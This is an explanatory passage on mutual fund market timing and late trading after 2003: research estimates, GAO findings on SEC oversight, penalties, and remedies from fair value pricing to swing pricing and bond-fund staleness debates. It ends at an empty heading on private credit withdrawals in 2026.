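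He tested several other explanations. Executives might have bought technology funds before announcing good earnings, but the result was nearly the same when he excluded the weeks in which most companies report. Large inflows might have pushed the market up, but for that to explain the result, $1 billion entering international funds would have had to raise the S&P 500 by 0.32 percent, which is far too much. He found that *b*₃ was about three times as large at companies that regulators had cited for late trading. This is good evidence, although he warned that regulators may have used similar methods to choose their targets.

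The apparent late trading stopped after the investigation became public. In international funds, the estimate fell from 3.2 basis points a year in January–August 2003 to 0.6 in September–December, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The timing is suggestive, but four months is a short period, and the 2002 estimate was also 0.6, though with a much wider margin of error. I think the hour-by-hour pattern is stronger evidence than this drop.

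Statistically significant signs of late trading appeared at 39 of 66 fund companies. Chance should produce such signs at only three or four. Not all 39 companies necessarily took part, since a broker could trade late without telling the fund. When the SEC asked large fund companies about late trading, just over 10 percent admitted that they had known of it in their funds. More than a quarter of the brokers who answered a similar request said customers had sometimes placed or confirmed orders after hours.

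Zitzewitz also calculated how much a trader could gain each year, compared with someone who held the same funds throughout:

| Funds | Timing only | Late trading only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| International stock | 37.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| US stock | 3.2% | 10.7% | 13.6% |
| US technology | 2.4% | 18.7% | 20.9% |

Late trading, which was illegal, added only about three percentage points to the return a timer could earn legally in international funds. Yet roughly 30 percent of the money timing those funds also seems to have traded late. Zitzewitz suggests that the largest traders had already put as much money as they could into timing international funds, and needed late trading to profit from US funds, whose prices were nearly current at 4:00. Once they could trade late, he suggests, they did so in international funds too.

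Timing was legal, but it cost investors far more than late trading, which was illegal. Zitzewitz estimated that timing diluted international funds about 30 times as much in 2001 as late trading did in an average year, and that total losses from timing were nearly $5 billion a year.

### Why the SEC did not look

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated why a state prosecutor had found the abuses before the industry's main regulator did. Its report, *Mutual Fund Trading Abuses* (2005), draws on interviews with SEC staff and the records of 11 fund companies with timing or late trading violations.

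SEC examiners did not check for timing abuses before September 2003. They had limited time and ranked other dangers higher, such as managers who inflated returns or took hidden risks. Timing was not illegal in itself. The examiners also reasoned that a fund company had its own incentive to stop it, because timing lowers returns, low returns drive away investors, and the company's fees depend on how much money investors leave with it. Company officials also told them that "market timing police" were already enforcing the limits.

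The timing police did suspend ordinary customers who traded too often. When they caught a favored customer, other officials overruled them, and some kept separate lists of exempt customers. If an examiner had asked whether the company had a control, the company would have truthfully said yes. GAO's first lesson was that examiners should test controls themselves, at least at a sample of companies and even where the risk looks low. They could, for instance, read the list of exceptions or check some transactions.

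Simple checks might have been enough to detect the trading. Spitzer (2003) told a House subcommittee that one fund had paid out more than 17 times its average assets in redemptions, as if all its investors had left every three weeks. Redemptions at a long-term fund should be far lower. He was criticizing the funds' directors, who had these figures, but examiners could have made the same comparison.

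GAO's second lesson was that the SEC needed a better way to notice and weigh outside evidence. Academic studies had described the losses, and one author had suggested in 2002 that managers might be profiting from them. Another part of the SEC had for years been urging funds to correct their stale prices. In early 2003, an insider gave the SEC's Boston office documents suggesting that a local fund company was failing to control timing by its customers. The office took no action because it saw no clear violation of federal law, since the company's prospectus was too vague to prove a broken promise. The insider then went to Massachusetts regulators, who obtained a settlement. GAO accepted that the office might have been right about the law, but noted that the documents contradicted the assumption that companies would police timing in their own interest.

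The third lesson concerned the companies' compliance staff. In most of the 11 cases, they had found the deals, some as early as 1998, but lacked the independence to stop them. One compliance officer wrote to his chief executive in January 2003 that the company was a "timer-friendly complex". At another company, the staff warned the chairman in 2000 to stop timing funds, but he continued until 2003. The SEC did not routinely ask for all such internal reports, partly because it feared companies would stop writing them. GAO thought it more likely that companies would take more care if they expected the SEC to read the reports.

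GAO acknowledged that secret deals of this kind were a new type of fraud and doubted that examiners would have found them even with the broader document requests the SEC introduced in late 2002. The SEC later told its examiners to ask about internal compliance reviews and to assess compliance officers' effectiveness. It rejected GAO's proposal that it collect every company's annual compliance report, citing a federal law that limits paperwork.

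### Penalties and withdrawals

By February 2005 the SEC had settled with 14 investment advisers, the companies that manage funds. According to a second GAO report, published that spring under the same main title, the penalties ranged from $2 million to $140 million and averaged $56 million. Before 2003, the SEC's penalties had mostly been under $20 million. Some executives also paid as much as $30 million or received lifetime bans from the industry.

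Criminal prosecutors charged at least 12 people with late trading but generally did not prosecute timing, even though timing cost investors more. They told GAO that late trading was simple to prosecute because the law plainly forbids it, while a timing case required them to prove fraud in conduct that was otherwise legal.

McCabe puts the total of all official penalties, repayments and compulsory fee cuts at $3.7 billion. That is less than Zitzewitz's estimate of what timing cost fund shareholders in a single year, although his estimate also covers companies that paid nothing.

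Investors also punished the companies. Houge and Wellman found that shares in the companies under investigation, or in their parent firms, fell by about 5 percent on average in the three days around the news. Within six months, the companies' fund assets had fallen by almost 13 percent relative to other fund companies'. McCabe cites a study by Choi and Kahan, which found net withdrawals of 19 percent of assets within a year, with larger withdrawals where penalties were stiffer and press coverage was heavier. Fund investors had mostly stayed while timers were diluting their shares, presumably because few could see it happening.

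### Were conflicts of interest the cause?

Spitzer blamed conflicts of interest. A fund's directors are supposed to protect its investors, but the chairman almost always came from the management company, and directors seldom replaced the company or negotiated lower fees.

Zitzewitz had tested a version of this idea before the scandal. He found that funds with higher expenses, and those with more insiders on their boards, acted more slowly and less effectively to protect shareholders from dilution. This is a correlation, and a badly run company might have high costs, a weak board and poor pricing without any one causing the others. His other argument has held up better. Companies preferred fees and trading limits to correcting their prices, even though corrected prices would have worked against every timer. He suggested that this might be because managers can waive a fee or a limit for a chosen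 customer. Investigators later found that many companies had done this.

McCabe doubts that this explains enough, because he calculates that the deals would have lost money for the management companies even if nobody had found out. Timing lowered the fund's returns, so its assets grew more slowly, it attracted less new money, and the company earned lower fees for years afterward.

Suppose a timer leaves $10 million in sticky assets and trades another $50 million, and the company earns $600,000 a year by charging 1 percent on both. If the timer makes 35 percent a year on the $50 million, the low end of Zitzewitz's range, other holders lose $17.5 million a year. The company's annual fees from those holders are then $175,000 lower after one year, $350,000 lower after two and $700,000 lower after four. By then the deal costs the company more each year than it brings in, and the lost fees continue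 after the timer leaves. This result depends on the timer trading often and well. If the timer made only 10 percent or so a year, as twelve trades might earn, the company would come out ahead for more than a decade, unless poor returns also drove investors away.

McCabe's estimate of the damage is much larger than earlier ones. In the three years before the scandal, the funds that timers had used trailed comparable funds by 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points a year. Some of this gap probably had other causes. Deals began as early as 1995, but he found no overall loss before 2000. By his main measure, the funds also still lagged in the year to August 2004, after most of the timing had ended. His conclusion that the deals were unprofitable is plausible for heavily timed funds but less certain for the rest.

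Even if the companies lost money, their executives may have gained. In the example, the deal looks good for the first three years, and a sales manager may not care about what happens after that. Houge and Wellman report that timing deals set sales staff against portfolio managers, whose pay often depended on returns. One portfolio manager at Columbia wrote that the timers' trading had become "unbearable". But McCabe points out that senior executives approved the deals at almost every company, and some of them owned large stakes and so shared in the later losses. He also finds that impatience could explain the deals only if the executives cared very little about future income. He cites Qian's finding that the companies involved tended to have investors who reacted less to poor returns. That would have made the deals cheaper, but McCabe estimates that they still weren't worthwhile.

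None of these explanations fully accounts for the deals, and McCabe leaves the question open. He concludes that the SEC's staff correctly judged timing to be against the companies' long-term interests but wrongly expected the companies to act accordingly.

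## Fair value pricing, fees and trading limits, 2001 to 2010

The prosecutions punished fund companies for favoring certain customers, but the stale prices that made timing profitable remained. Funds had five main ways to deal with stale prices, and some had tried most of these before 2003.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value pricing | The price itself | The fund, which has to produce and defend an estimate |
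| Redemption fee | The profit from a quick sale | Anyone who sells soon after buying |
| Limit on round trips | How often an investor can trade | Frequent traders of every kind |
| Stricter order deadline | When an order has to reach the fund | People who invest through brokers and pension plans |
| Tracing | Whether the fund can recognize a trader | Brokers and plan administrators, who supply the data |

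Ciccotello, Edelen and colleagues compared several of these remedies in *Trading at Stale Prices with Modern Technology* (2002), the year before the scandal. They pointed out that correcting the price is attractive mainly because it costs nothing to investors who sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.

### Correcting the price

Fair value pricing uses the same pattern that timers exploited: when US shares rise after Tokyo has closed, a fund can estimate how much higher Japanese shares will open. Chua, Lai and Wu (2008), in *Effective Fair Pricing of International Mutual Funds*, describe the method that Goetzmann and colleagues had proposed in 2001:

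1. Using past data, estimate how the fund's price responds to the previous day's US market: *R*ₜ = *a* + *bM*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ. Here *R*ₜ is the percentage change in the uncorrected NAV, *M*ₜ₋₁ is the previous day's return on the S&P 500, and *e*ₜ is the part that the index does not predict.
2. At 4:00, multiply the estimated *b* by today's US return, *M*ₜ.
3. Adjust the old price: corrected NAV = uncorrected NAV × (1 + *bM*ₜ). The constant *a* is close to zero, so the fund can ignore it.

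Suppose the $10 fund from the first section estimates from past data that *b* is 0.6. The US market rises 3 percent, so the fund raises its price by 1.8 percent and sells shares at $10.18. Its assets turn out to be worth $10.20 a share, so the correction captured 90 percent of the rise. A trader who invests $1 million now gets about 98,230 shares instead of 100,000, and gains about $1,800 instead of $18,180.

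Even the $1,800 is a reliable profit only if the trader knows that the correction is too small. If the fund's estimate of *b* is too high as often as it is too low, and nobody can tell which, his gains and losses cancel out. If the estimate is always too low, he can still profit by buying after US rallies, and if it is always too high, he can buy after US declines, when the fund marks its shares down too far.

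Chalmers and colleagues designed a correction for US funds that adjusts each holding's price separately. It multiplies the stock's last price by 1 + *βF*ᵢ, where *F*ᵢ is the return on stock index futures between that stock's last trade and the close, and *β* is the fund's sensitivity to the market. The price of a stock that last traded at 3:59 barely changes, while the price of one that last traded at 2:00 is adjusted for two hours of market movement.

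### How much predictability the formulas removed

Chalmers and colleagues tested their correction on a simulated copy of a real small-company fund, using trading records from January 1998 to November 1999. They also tried a simpler method, valuing each stock at the midpoint between dealers' current buying and selling quotes.

| Price used in the NAV | Correlation of one day's return with the next | Share of return predicted by futures (R²) | Gain per trade |
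|---|---|---|---|
| Last trade | 0.33 | 7.2% | 0.45% |
| Midpoint of quotes | 0.33 | 7.2% | 0.44% |
| Last trade, updated with futures | 0.15 | 1.9% | 0.20% |

The quotes made no difference, which surprised the researchers because dealers are supposed to update them even when nobody trades. Updating with futures removed about three quarters of the R² but only a little over half the gain. This is roughly as expected, since a trader's profit depends on the square root of R². The changes to individual prices were small. Half were under about 3 cents a share, and 90 percent were under 12 cents.

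Chua and colleagues tested the Goetzmann formula on simulated versions of 16 US funds that held only Japanese stocks. The formula removed much of the predictability, but traders could still exploit what was left. A fund that corrects its price with the S&P 500 accounts only for news reflected in that index. Futures on Japan's Nikkei 225 index trade in Chicago during US hours, and an investor who used only those futures as a signal could profit from the corrected price.

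Another weakness of the formula is that *b* describes the fund's past portfolio. If the manager has since sold banks and bought exporters, the correction itself relies on old information.

Chua and colleagues therefore corrected each stock separately and then added up the fund's current holdings. For each stock, they used stepwise regression to choose from a list of possible predictors, including the US and Japanese markets, industry returns and the exchange rate. This method adds the most useful predictor first, then the next, and they stopped when no remaining predictor was significant at the 1 percent level. The Goetzmann formula uses returns through the end of the next US trading day, most of which nobody can forecast, so they had their regression predict returns only up to Tokyo's next opening.

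Their estimates came closer to the next day's opening prices, and traders using any of the rival methods they tested could not have made a significant profit against those estimates. This is strong evidence about the methods tested, but a trader using a predictor they didn't test might still do better. Traders can also study a published formula, and Chalmers and colleagues warned that someone might find a loophole in any mechanical rule, including their own.

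The most favorable figure comes from Ananth Madhavan of Barclays Global Investors, who used the overnight returns of 10,000 foreign stocks in 2001. He found that fair value pricing cut timers' profits by 91.7 percent, according to the trade magazine Financial Advisor. This is far better than the result for the small US company fund, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Nearly all foreign closing prices were hours old, while a good part of the predictability in US funds may have had a cause other than stale prices. Any such percentage also depends on how well the researcher assumes timers can forecast.

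### Significant events and quiet days

A fund also has to decide when to apply the correction. In the *April 2001 Letter to the ICI Regarding Valuation Issues* (2001), SEC staff told the industry's trade association that a fund must use fair value after a "significant event". A significant event was anything between the foreign close and 4:00 that would affect a security's value, such as a company announcement, a natural disaster or a large market move. Funds could watch for these events with trigger points, such as a set percentage change in foreign stock futures. The staff also wanted funds to check their estimates against the next day's opening prices.

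The staff added that a fund may not replace a market price that is still valid. Together, the two instructions gave a cautious fund a reason to correct its prices only after large moves. Financial Planning's *In Fair Value Pricing, Confusion Reigns* (2001) reported that executives thought the letter had raised more questions than it answered. Ciccotello and colleagues argued that every day is a significant event when prices are stale. The SEC withdrew the letter in September 2022.

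Triggers leave small errors uncorrected. Suppose the $10 fund corrects its price only when the US market moves by at least half a percent. If the market rises 0.45 percent and the fund's assets gain 0.3 percent, the NAV stays at $10, and a trader with $1 million gains about $2,700. That is much less than $18,180, but days like this are common. A timer who averages 0.2 percent on 60 such days a year makes more than 12 percent, if he can trade for free.

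Many international funds used fair value pricing when the S&P 500 moved by at least half a percent. At an industry conference in 2007, Zitzewitz estimated that this trigger had removed stale prices about 85 percent of the time before the scandal but only about 50 percent by 2007, according to InvestmentNews' *Fund anti-abuse provisions set to take effect* (2007). Markets had become calmer, so fewer days reached the trigger, and moves below it had become more useful to timers. A fixed trigger therefore protects a fund less when volatility falls.

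Zitzewitz wanted funds to correct their prices every day. Interactive Data sold fair value estimates to 146 fund companies, but fewer than 40 percent of them did this. Many others corrected prices only after the market moved by at least half a percent.

In April 2004, the SEC voted to make funds explain in their prospectuses when they would use fair value pricing and what effect it would have. Another SEC rule required funds to have procedures for keeping their published promises about market timing.

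The SEC's staff defined fair value as what a fund could reasonably expect to get for a security if it sold it now. Even perfect daily correction of prices to that value would therefore leave the momentum that Blume and Keim considered the main source of predictability in US funds. Only a remedy that makes trading more expensive or less frequent would affect a timer who relies on momentum.

### Redemption fees

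A redemption fee is a percentage of the sale that the fund keeps when an investor sells shares soon after buying them. In the $10 fund, the trader who bought on 2 percent news has shares worth about $1,018,180. A 2 percent fee on that is about $20,360, which leaves him with a loss of about $2,180 that goes to the other holders.

After 3 percent news, his shares are worth about $1,027,270, and he makes about $6,700 after the fee. He breaks even on a trade of this size when the news is about 2.2 percent. The table gives his profit or loss under each remedy, assuming the fund corrects its price every day and captures 90 percent of the news.

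| News | No remedy | 90% correction | 2% fee | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $2,730 | $270 | −$17,330 | −$19,730 |
| 2% | $18,180 | $1,790 | −$2,180 | −$18,250 |
| 3% | $27,270 | $2,660 | $6,730 | −$17,390 |
| 11% | $100,000 | $9,170 | $78,000 | −$11,010 |

The last row roughly matches the Hong Kong gap in October 1997. A fee does little on such a day, but it stops trades on the small moves that a correction tends to miss. Fidelity made a similar argument to the SEC in 2004, saying that in its experience fair value pricing worked on days of large moves but was less reliable when prices moved by a quarter or half of a percent. Kadlec also recommended moderate use of both remedies.

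Transaction fees were effective against ordinary timing, but most foreign stock funds without a sales commission did not charge them. Among those that did, the fee averaged 1.8 percent, according to Chalmers and colleagues. A timer gained about 1.7 percent on average from a round trip, so the fee would have taken the whole gain.

The Invesco European Fund introduced a 2 percent fee in May 1999 on shares held for less than 180 days. Ciccotello and colleagues report that its average net daily flows then fell from 3.5 percent of its assets to 0.5 percent. The drop is large and its timing is consistent with an effect of the fee, but the evidence comes from a single fund without a comparison group. Part of the drop also came from ordinary investors who put off selling.

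The main argument against redemption fees is that they also fall on investors who sell early for reasons unrelated to timing. A worker who loses his job a week after a pension contribution and has to sell pays the same 2 percent as a hedge fund. Fees can also discourage people from leaving a badly managed fund. If a fund waives the fee after 90 days, a timer who waits that long can still make about four round trips a year without paying it.

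In March 2004, the SEC proposed a mandatory 2 percent fee on fund shares sold within five business days of purchase. Most of the nearly 400 comments it received opposed the proposal. Many commenters worried that the fee would also apply to harmless transactions, such as rebalancing a retirement account. Two consumer groups wanted to allow fees of up to 5 percent on the quickest sales.

The SEC dropped the compulsory fee. Rule 22c-2, adopted in 2005, instead requires most funds' directors either to approve a fee or to decide that their fund does not need one. The fee cannot exceed 2 percent, must apply for at least seven days after a purchase, and must go to the fund. The SEC capped the fee to protect people who have to sell in an emergency, even though a capped fee alone could not stop timing after very large moves.

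### Limits on round trips

When a fund limits trades, a timer can still save them for the most profitable days. Ciccotello and colleagues cite a study of 109 international funds in which those that limited trading lost almost exactly as much to dilution as those that did not.

This does not prove that limits are useless, because the funds with the worst timing problems may have been the most likely to adopt them. But traders had many ways around the limits. Many company retirement plans let their members make unlimited exchanges, and about half of all fund purchases by shareholders went through such plans. A customer of a "fund supermarket", a brokerage that sells many companies' funds, could use up the trades one company allowed and move on to the next without opening a new account.

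Limits also annoyed ordinary customers. TIAA-CREF, which manages teachers' pensions, began restricting transfers in October 1999. After complaints that it had given too little notice, it announced a new rule allowing three transfers a month from an account. Anyone who exceeded that limit could not trade by telephone, internet or fax for six months. Ciccotello and colleagues worried that publicity about such limits might teach more people how to time funds.

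### The 4:00 "hard close"

Late trading required a different remedy, because intermediaries sent in orders during the evening and a fund could not tell when customers had placed them. In December 2003 the SEC (2003) proposed what the industry called a "hard close". An order would get that day's price only if it reached the fund, its main record keeper or a registered clearing agency by 4:00 p.m.

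The SEC also wanted to make orders irrevocable at 4:00, so that nobody could place an order in the afternoon and cancel it after the evening's news.

Most of the burden would have fallen on people who invest through intermediaries. Brokers would probably have needed their orders by about 2:00 p.m. to process them in time. Administrators of 401(k) plans (US workplace retirement accounts) said they probably could not process any orders the same day. The SEC expected most savers not to mind, since a day's delay is as likely to help them as to hurt them. Financial Planning's *SEC's Proposed 'Hard Close' Draws Critics* reported objections from plan sponsors, administrators and investors.

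The SEC also considered letting intermediaries keep sending orders in the evening if they used tamper-proof time stamps, certified their procedures every year and hired an outside auditor. It doubted this would work, because at least one broker had submitted late trades despite an annual audit.

The SEC did not adopt the hard close. It would have done little to limit timing in international funds, because a trader who decides at 2:00 has already seen most of the US trading day. It might have done more to limit timing in US funds, where the last two hours of trading were the most useful for predicting the next day's price. But anyone who dealt directly with a fund could still have ordered at 3:59.

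### Tracing traders through brokers

A fund cannot enforce a fee or a trading limit if it does not know who is trading. Brokers and pension plans usually hold their customers' shares in a single omnibus account, which appears in the fund's records under the intermediary's name. Funds and intermediaries each wanted the other to enforce the limits, and the SEC found that in some cases neither did.

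Rule 22c-2 therefore requires most funds to sign a written agreement with each intermediary. When the fund asks, the intermediary must supply its customers' identities and trades and block any customer the fund names. The blocking requirement matters because a broker earns money from active traders and has little reason to stop them. With names as well as account numbers, a fund has a better chance of noticing when a blocked trader returns through a new account.

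The SEC had first proposed weekly reports, but settled for reports on request after intermediaries complained about the expense. In September 2006, it amended the rule to reduce the number of agreements (SEC, 2006). It also moved the deadline for signing them to April 2007 and the deadline for being able to obtain the data to October 2007. Some funds still needed agreements with hundreds of firms. A lawyer at the fund company Eaton Vance said at an industry conference in March 2007 that some transactions would "fall through the cracks", InvestmentNews reported.

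Tracing is useful mainly because it makes other limits enforceable. It doesn't correct wrong prices, and a fund has to recognize timing before it can ask for a trader to be blocked.

### Qian's estimates of dilution

In *Stale Prices and the Performance Evaluation of Mutual Funds*, Qian (2010) estimated that stale prices lowered funds' measured alpha by about 0.4 percentage points a year, mostly because of dilution by short-term traders. Alpha is the part of a fund's return that its market risk does not explain.

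The model treats a fund's reported return as a mixture of two periods:

*r*\*ₜ = (1 − *η*)*r*ₜ + *ηr*ₜ₋₁,

where *r*ₜ is the true return and *η* is the share of news that arrives a period late. If new money equal to a fraction *f* of the fund's assets comes in just before the return, and the manager cannot invest it in time, the return shrinks to *r*\*ₜ/(1 + *f*). In the $10 fund, *f* was 10 percent, and a return of 2 percent became about 1.8 percent.

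Stale prices also work in the opposite direction by making a fund seem to move less with the market than it does, so the fund looks less risky and its manager looks more skilled. Qian found that this effect was small.

An earlier draft by Qian sorted funds by how stale their prices were. The stalest fifth lost an average of 34 basis points a year to dilution, and the least stale fifth lost 7. The draft used returns from 1961 to 2004, but its records of money entering and leaving the funds began in 1991, so the dilution estimates apply only from that year on. They provide little evidence about what happened after the reforms.

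These figures also rest on strong assumptions. Qian had only monthly flows and had to infer daily ones. The model assumes that long-term investors do not respond to recent short-term returns, so it can misclassify those who chase good performance as timers. The draft had no separate category for international funds, even though Greene and Hodges, who had daily data, found little sign of timing in US funds. The ranking of funds by staleness is therefore more convincing than the exact losses.

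Stale prices reduced performance less in funds with high sales commissions. This is consistent with commissions deterring timers, although these funds may also differ in other ways.

### Did timing end after 2003?

Timing probably fell a great deal. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, investors withdrew money from international funds at about twice the rate of US funds. A few years after the scandal, the research firm Strategic Insight found that the two rates were about equal, according to Financial Planning's *Timing International Funds Appears to Have Ended*. Timers had favored international funds, so the end of this gap is better evidence of a fall in timing than the general decline in withdrawals, which calmer markets could also explain. The evidence is still indirect, because withdrawal rates do not separate timers from other investors. Strategic Insight also noted that many active traders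 had moved to exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on the stock market all day.

Zitzewitz agreed in 2007 that timing had declined, but he thought it could come back as a profitable sideline for hedge funds.

It is harder to say which remedy caused the decline. The tracing system under Rule 22c-2 is very unlikely to have been the main cause, because observers were describing the decline before the rule required funds to be able to obtain the data. Fees had been spreading for years without solving the problem. The number of funds that charged them rose by 82 percent between the end of 1999 and March 2001, but Zitzewitz's estimate of dilution in international funds doubled between 1998–99 and 2001. Dilution might have risen even more without the fees, and some funds probably introduced them because timing was getting worse.

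Fair value pricing spread quickly after the scandal, and by late 2003 most of the largest fund companies used it. The Preferred Group, a small fund company in Illinois, adopted an automated system that October. Its president said the system's corrections had been accurate, but that the company had already slowed timing "dramatically" with other measures, including a 120-day holding period and withdrawal from fund supermarkets. If Zitzewitz was right about triggers, many funds' prices were still exploitable on about half of all days in 2007, though far fewer people seemed to be exploiting them by then.

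That gap suggests that prosecution and publicity caused much of the decline in timing. The largest timers had depended on fund companies' permission, and after September 2003 a company that gave it risked a large penalty and the loss of many investors. Repricing and fees then made timing less profitable for anyone who tried it without permission. Calmer markets also helped by reducing the pricing errors.

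A proper test would compare funds that corrected their prices with similar funds that did not, over the same months. Morningstar, the fund research company, had not made this comparison when Financial Advisor asked about it. Its analyst said that funds used different methods and that it was hard to tell how often they applied them.

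## Funds whose assets have no live price, 2016 to 2026

Fair value pricing suited foreign stock funds because a related market was open at 4:00. A fund could estimate the next opening prices in Tokyo from prices in New York and check the estimate the following morning.

Many bonds and nearly all private loans have no live price. *Monetary Policy and Fragility in Corporate Bond Funds* (Kuong, O'Donovan and Zhang, 2023) cites a finding that corporate bonds traded on average once every four and a half days between 2004 and 2008. A loan that a fund makes directly to a company may never trade before the borrower repays it. The fund has to model what a buyer would pay, and someone has to choose the inputs, such as the chance of default. An error in the modeled price can last for weeks or longer.

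The person who chooses an asset's value often works for the fund's manager, who earns more when the reported value is higher. Advisor Perspectives' *Stale Pricing and the Risk to Bond Fund Investors* (2022) notes that funds with poor returns or likely withdrawals have the strongest incentive to smooth their values. InvestmentNews' opinion article *Chekhov's gun* (2026) says that in older private credit funds, which locked investors in for years, the manager's income did not depend directly on each quarter's NAV. That changes when investors buy and redeem at the NAV.

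Bond mutual funds can consult one live market, that for exchange-traded funds. Kashyap, in *Factset Corporate Bond Mutual Funds*, reports that in periods of stress, price moves in exchange-traded funds predict later moves in bond mutual funds. Investors can see those prices too, so if a fund ignores them, its investors can use them to predict its NAV.

### Rule 2a-5

In December 2020 the SEC adopted Rule 2a-5, which sets minimum standards for determining fair value. A market price counts as "readily available" only if it is a reliable, unadjusted quote for the identical asset in an active market. Funds must use fair value for everything else, including assets whose price estimates they buy from a pricing service.

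According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a fund that holds assets with no live price must choose a valuation method for each kind of asset, apply it consistently and test its accuracy at set intervals. It must also monitor its pricing services and have a process for challenging their prices.

The fund's board may assign the job of valuing the assets to the management company, which must then keep portfolio managers from determining the values or exerting "substantial influence" on them. The company must report to the board every quarter, give it the test results every year, and tell it about any material pricing error within five business days.

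This partly follows GAO's advice, after the 2003 scandal, to test controls instead of asking whether they exist. But the fund chooses its own tests, and a company that profits from a high valuation can still be the one that sets it. Portfolio managers can still contribute because they know the assets best, and Ropes & Gray expects the line between contributing and influencing to be hard to draw. A test also needs something to compare the estimate with, such as the next trade in a bond, and for a private loan there may be nothing until the borrower repays or defaults.

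### Dilution from old prices and from trading costs

Since about 2010, much of the argument over fund pricing has been about a loss that can occur even when the NAV is exactly right. Suppose the fund with 1,000,000 shares at $10 holds bonds, and investors redeem 100,000 shares. The fund sells bonds to raise the $1 million, and selling them costs 1 percent, or $10,000. The investors who left received the full $10 a share, so those who stayed pay that cost.

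A stale NAV causes a separate loss. If the bonds are really worth $9.80 a share, the investors who stay lose another $20,000, as in the first section's example, bringing their total loss to $30,000.

An investor can profit from the stale price only if he knows something the NAV does not yet reflect, but expecting other people to leave is enough reason to withdraw and avoid the trading cost. This second incentive can cause a run, in which investors withdraw because they expect others to, even if the NAV is perfectly current.

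New money also affects the two losses differently. If purchases match redemptions, the fund doesn't have to sell anything, so it has no trading cost. If the NAV is stale and too high, the existing holders still lose nothing, but the buyers overpay by exactly what the sellers gain.

### Swing pricing

Swing pricing charges trading costs to the investors who cause them. When a day's net flow passes a threshold, the fund adjusts its NAV by a percentage called the swing factor, and everyone who trades that day gets the adjusted price. In the example, a swing of 1 percent would reduce the price to $9.90, and the $10,000 saved would pay for selling the bonds. If the NAV were also 2 percent too high, the remaining holders would still lose about $20,000. A larger swing could cover that loss too, but the fund would have to know how overstated its NAV was.

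In 2016 the SEC adopted a rule permitting swing pricing, and the rule took effect in November 2018. No US fund has used it. One likely reason is that a fund needs to know the day's net flow before it sets the price, but brokers and pension plans send many of their orders in the evening.

In November 2022, the SEC proposed to make swing pricing mandatory for most mutual funds other than money market funds. It also proposed a hard close, as it had in 2003, but this time so that funds would know their flows before setting the price. The old objection still applied, because people who invest through brokers and workplace plans would face earlier deadlines.

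Fund companies opposed the SEC's swing pricing plan. Democratic lawmakers also opposed it, warning that it would heavily burden people saving for retirement. Mutual funds hold more than 60 percent of 401(k) assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Ditches ‘Swing Pricing’ Requirement for Mutual Funds* (2024), which reported the SEC's retreat that August. The agency's spring 2024 agenda listed the proposal as withdrawn and due to return in a new form, but the fall agenda omitted it, Ropes & Gray noted.

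Some bond funds seem to do something similar without announcing it. In a paper for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, Choi, Kronlund and Oh compared how 753 US bond funds valued the same bonds at month-end from 2008 to 2022. A fund with a net outflow of 1 percent that day valued its bonds about 0.04 percent lower than other funds did. The effect was stronger for bonds that were costly to trade or had no recent recorded trade, and it appeared almost entirely when funds had net outflows. Bond exchange-traded funds, which are less exposed to trading costs, did not show this pattern.

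This "silent swing" protects the remaining holders a little. Two funds can also report different values for the same bond on the same day because their customers behaved differently, and the customers cannot see this.

### The dispute over bond funds

Choi, Kronlund and Oh (2022), in *Sitting bucks*, measured how stale bond fund prices were in 4,551 US funds from 1998 to 2020. Like Chalmers and colleagues, they looked for autocorrelation in returns. They found that returns were predictable over days and weeks, especially in crises. Investors withdrew more from funds that were temporarily overvalued, and long-term holders lost about $1.2 billion a year. Choi and colleagues attribute the stale prices to weak fair value practices that survived the reforms after 2003.

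The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade association, replied that such losses are too small to cause a run. ICI's *Setting the Record Straight on Dilution, First-Mover Advantage, and Financial Stability Risk* gives an example with deliberately extreme numbers. If investors withdraw 5 percent of a fund's assets in one day and meeting the withdrawals costs 3 percent of that amount, the fund loses 0.15 percent (15 basis points). ICI (2023) estimates far lower losses for 2009 to 2022, at 3 to 6 basis points a year for high-yield bond funds and 0.2 to 2 basis points for core bond funds, which mostly hold safer debt.

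The two sides disagree less about size than they seem to. Corporate bond funds held about $3 trillion in 2020, according to Kuong and colleagues, and $1.2 billion is 4 basis points of that. The comparison is rough because the $1.2 billion also covers other bond funds and earlier years, when funds were smaller.

ICI's example works well for trading costs but understates the incentive that a stale price creates. With trading costs, an investor who leaves with the crowd avoids only his share, about 0.15 percent, and few people would sell for that. If the NAV is 3 percent too high and 5 percent of the fund leaves, the remaining holders again lose about 0.15 percent, but each investor who leaves avoids a 3 percent loss on his own money.

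The same problem affects ICI's figures for March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted bond markets. ICI estimates that dilution in US high-yield funds peaked at about 5 basis points a day, against typical daily price moves of 150 basis points, and concludes that investors were reacting to the market. Its methods, taken from Zitzewitz and from Choi and colleagues, count a fall in NAV over the days after a redemption as a gain to redeemers, so the figures include the effect of stale prices as well as costs. If investors redeemed 1 percent of a fund on a day with 5 basis points of dilution, they were paid about 5 percent too much.

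ICI's better evidence is a comparison with separately managed accounts, whose owners hold their bonds directly and bear their own selling costs. Investors withdrew 4.5 percent of the assets in these accounts that month, and 4.9 percent of the assets in taxable bond funds. If fund pricing had driven most of the withdrawals, the gap should have been much wider. The comparison does not rule out a small group of investors who timed their exits, as Choi and colleagues describe.

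Kuong and colleagues looked for that behavior around interest rate decisions. Bond prices fall when rates rise, and investors can often predict the Federal Reserve's increases from futures prices several days ahead. But the NAVs of many corporate bond funds don't fully adjust until about a week after the Fed meets. Using daily data from 2009 to 2019, they found that a predicted increase of a quarter point was associated with extra withdrawals of 0.23 percent of assets in the four days before the meeting, and 0.29 percent in the funds with the stalest NAVs. They found no significant effect in Treasury, stock or index bond funds, whose prices are much more current, so a general dislike of rising rates is unlikely to explain the withdrawals. This pattern is the strongest evidence that bond fund investors exploit old prices.

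They also found that when bonds were hard to sell, the funds with the stalest NAVs had withdrawals 12 to 30 percent smaller than other funds. Suppose a share was worth $100 and the NAV moves only halfway to any new value. In calm markets, investors might leave only if the value falls to $96. The NAV is then $98, so leaving earns them $2. In a panic, they might want to leave even when a share is worth $104, because they fear the costs that other investors' withdrawals will impose on them. The NAV is then $102, so leaving costs them $2, and some stay. A more accurate NAV would remove that deterrent and could make a run worse.

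### Withdrawals from private credit funds in 2026

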